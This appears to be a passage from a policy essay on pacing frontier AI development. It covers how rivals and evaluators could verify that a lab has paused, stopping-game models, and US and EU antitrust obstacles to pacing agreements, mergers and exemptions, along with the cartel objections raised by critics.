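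AI companies sometimes hold models back from release. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model between February and June. On November 24, Axios reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, this gap between internal and public models allows a firm to race in secret.

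Officials receive incident reports sooner than competitors do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report incidents to the government within 72 hours. These reports cover accidents, so a firm that quietly broke a promised pause without causing an accident would have nothing to report.

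Securities law may provide better evidence. In a filing on October 26, five weeks before Amodei announced the delay publicly, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches is otherwise scornful of the announcement, but believes the schedule really did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. However, nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins.

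Evaluators with access to a company's records could close much of this gap. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The companies had already been describing similar acceleration, but many forecasters shortened their timelines only after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi asks why it took three people from METR to convince them. In the stopping models, a company's own account of its speed is cheap talk, while an outsider's account is closer to monitoring.

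OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names METR and the research organisations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they receive model checkpoints, source code and training data as each evaluation requires. They study alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of them is responsible for telling rivals whether OpenAI is keeping to an agreed pace.

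Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

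The table shows how quickly others could confirm each part of a stop. The times for evaluators are estimates because no company has yet asked an evaluator to certify a stop to its competitors.

| Part of a stop | Who could confirm it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| No new releases | Anyone, though not the reason | Months |
| No new training run | Evaluators with access to computing records | Days, or months if rivals must wait for a published report |
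| New model kept out of capabilities research | Evaluators who can see how staff use it | Days, but subject to dispute over what counts as safety research |
| Serious incident | State officials | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York from 2027 |

Stopping is much faster than confirming that it has happened. IT之家, citing OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that since the September accident OpenAI has been able to cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

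Watching a data centre from a distance reveals little about what it is doing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says that a data centre training a successor model looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. It compares this with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed tests underground, where other countries could not detect them from afar. Amodei's model for an international speed limit is the arms control treaty SALT, but SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count.

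If the unit of time in the stationary example with doubtful rivals is a year, faster confirmation makes a firm only slightly more willing to stop first. A firm that learns of its rival's stop after four months on average will stop first if it sees at least a 7 percent chance that the rival is rational. Cutting the average lag to a week lowers that threshold to 5 percent. It also raises the belief needed for the firms to stop together on an agreed date from 24 to 82 percent, because each would rather wait the extra week for confirmation. The example's hazard is invented, but the comparison suggests that evaluators would do more good by changing what companies believe about one another than by speeding up confirmation.

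### Agreement, joint venture or merger

A coordinated monopoly would need one of three legal forms, and the simplest, a pact between competitors, is the most legally suspect. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pacing pact looks like an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Mercatus Center researchers think collaboration between AI firms can often help competition, but they too list restricting output and suppressing innovation among the harms that should concern the authorities.

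In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a response to Anthropic's June proposal, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might block such an agreement. In the nearest precedent, the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest American car makers in January 1969 over their cooperation on pollution controls. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed to share patents on pollution-control devices and to install them only at the same time, so that no company would gain by being first. The companies settled later that year without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to hold back one another's work on the devices.

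Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the pact was illegal. The case also differs from AI pacing because the car makers allegedly delayed a safety technology, while AI companies would be delaying a dangerous one so that safety research could catch up.

That difference may not protect a pact in court. In 1978, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court refused to accept that competition itself could be too dangerous, and left such judgements to Congress. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint slowdown on the grounds that racing is dangerous. They would have a better chance with a shared testing standard, which leaves each company free to develop as fast as it can meet the standard.

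European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that limit or control technical development. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. An agreement can qualify for an exemption if its benefits reach consumers, the restriction is indispensable to those benefits, and substantial competition remains. Safety could count as a benefit, but a pact among all the leading developers would have difficulty meeting the last condition.

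Neither system forbids a company from stopping on its own or because it has seen a rival stop. The equilibria in Fudenberg and Koh's models therefore do not require an illegal agreement, since each firm acts in its own interest given what it observes. But firms also need matching expectations, such as a common date for stopping, and the easiest way to form them is to talk. In both jurisdictions, an exchange of plans between competitors can help prove collusion.

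Antitrust law treats joint ventures more leniently when they produce something. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act directs courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against its harm to competition. It also limits private damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss, for ventures that notify the authorities. Holland & Knight consider this only partial protection for pacing. A joint laboratory for safety research would fit the statute well, but a venture meant to reduce its members' research elsewhere would not.

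A merger would remove the need for any agreement or monitoring between the two firms, but it would face the closest legal scrutiny. US authorities measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. Under their 2023 guidelines, a merger in a highly concentrated market is presumed illegal if it raises this total by more than 100 points. A merger of two firms with 40 percent each would raise it by 3,200. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes an arrangement short of a merger, in which OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to building AGI and start assisting it.

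Some rival AI developers already have an owner in common. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and also holds shares in Anthropic. An owner with shares in two rivals bears part of the harm that each does to the other, so its interests are closer to those of a coordinated pair. But a minority owner may have no say over how fast a laboratory works.

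### The exemption that Amodei asked for

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay asked for an antitrust waiver to let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies resisted, fearing that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

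Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects responses to the idea of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Others thought an exemption unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern.

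Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "safety" for two kinds of cooperation, sharing technical information and agreeing to limit development. A 2014 policy statement by the two US agencies reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, and Woodward mentioned it as a possible model. Mondaq cautions that the statement does not settle what companies may agree about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Kanter can therefore be right about sharing test results while Amodei is right that a joint limit on the pace of development needs legal protection.

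General guidance would not have filled the gap either. The US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. aicentral reports that the comment period closed in May with no new guidelines issued.

Regulation avoids the antitrust risk that voluntary standards would create, because companies that obey a law have not made a pact. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei calls regulation the most effective method of pacing because it also covers companies that are unwilling to cooperate. His November principles would let authorities block the training or use of a model whose safety had not kept up with its capability. But he expects legislation to be slow and wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic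 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### The cartel objection

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, replied to the September essay by telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". He wrote that their two companies were the frontier, so they could slow down without a waiver, a regulator or evaluators to police anyone else. He added that they had commercial reasons to do so, because a damaging cyberattack by their products would expose them to huge liability and customers prefer predictable models. If they refused to slow down without new rules, he would conclude that they wanted regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the officials meant to regulate it. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) prints his post.

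Sacks has a good case when a company faces a danger of its own making, and the pauses of 2026 support it. His case is weaker when the danger is shared, since a firm that stopped alone in the prize contest did far worse than one whose rival also stopped. Sacks wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but it is unclear whether competition law allows such an agreement.

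His premise of a secure duopoly may also be wrong. Townhall's later article *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts Meta's open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. If so, two companies that stopped without binding anyone else to stop would soon lose control of the frontier.

The stopping models suggest a way to test whether the proposed slowdown is just a means of raising profits, which is to ask whether the firms would still want the pact if the technology were harmless. In the prize contest and the market with falling costs, they would not, because joint progress raises both firms' profits. They would want the pact even if the technology were harmless if each firm's progress reduced its rival's profits by more than it raised its own.

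Research costs nothing in those models, so they leave out a further motive that real companies have, which is to save money. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years. Competitors that agreed to spend less could profit even if AI posed no danger. The test therefore does not clear the AI companies of suspicion, and a regulator would have to check that a pact restricted dangerous development rather than spending in general.

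Another version of the objection concerns companies outside the pact. Amodei wants governments to make competitors accept the evaluators that Anthropic has already accepted, and Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this a classic way of raising rivals' costs. An earlier Il Foglio article, *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), considers the evaluators a credible commitment because they require Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality, but says the plan's other two steps serve to bind competitors as well. Townhall adds that a large company absorbs the fixed cost of audits more easily than a start-up.

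Amodei told critics in August that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage, according to Fortune (2026). His November principles apply only to developers at or near the frontier. This limit protects small start-ups better than it protects a well-funded challenger, which would become subject to the full requirements just as it caught up. The principles would also leave companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had followed the rules, which addresses Townhall's complaint that the first essay ignored product liability.

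Another weakness is that the evaluators may not be independent. The American Conservative points to financial and family ties between METR's funders and Anthropic, and reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Such ties do not show that any finding is wrong, but a rival will act on an evaluator's report only if it believes it, and a rival that suspects favouritism may trust the report no more than a company's own promises. thezvi, who favours stronger restraint than Amodei does, worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies could also meet the formal requirements of an audit while avoiding its purpose.

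### What concentrated control would cost

Even a pact that made AI safer would give a few people a great deal of power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is currently winning. This objection is stronger against a merged developer, because its owner would decide when to stop and restart development, and no competitor would be left to expose a bad decision or offer customers an alternative.

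Customers would probably also pay more, as they did in the market with falling costs. A public regulator could oversee the monopoly, but regulators can come to serve the companies they supervise. For example, according to Townhall, the US Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

Some proposals try to slow the dangerous work without concentrating control. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first defining when automated AI research poses severe risks. Beyond that point, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The companies would still compete. Fist and colleagues also want better verification technology, so that parties that distrust each other could check compliance with an agreement, and they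 reject any measure that would systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories.
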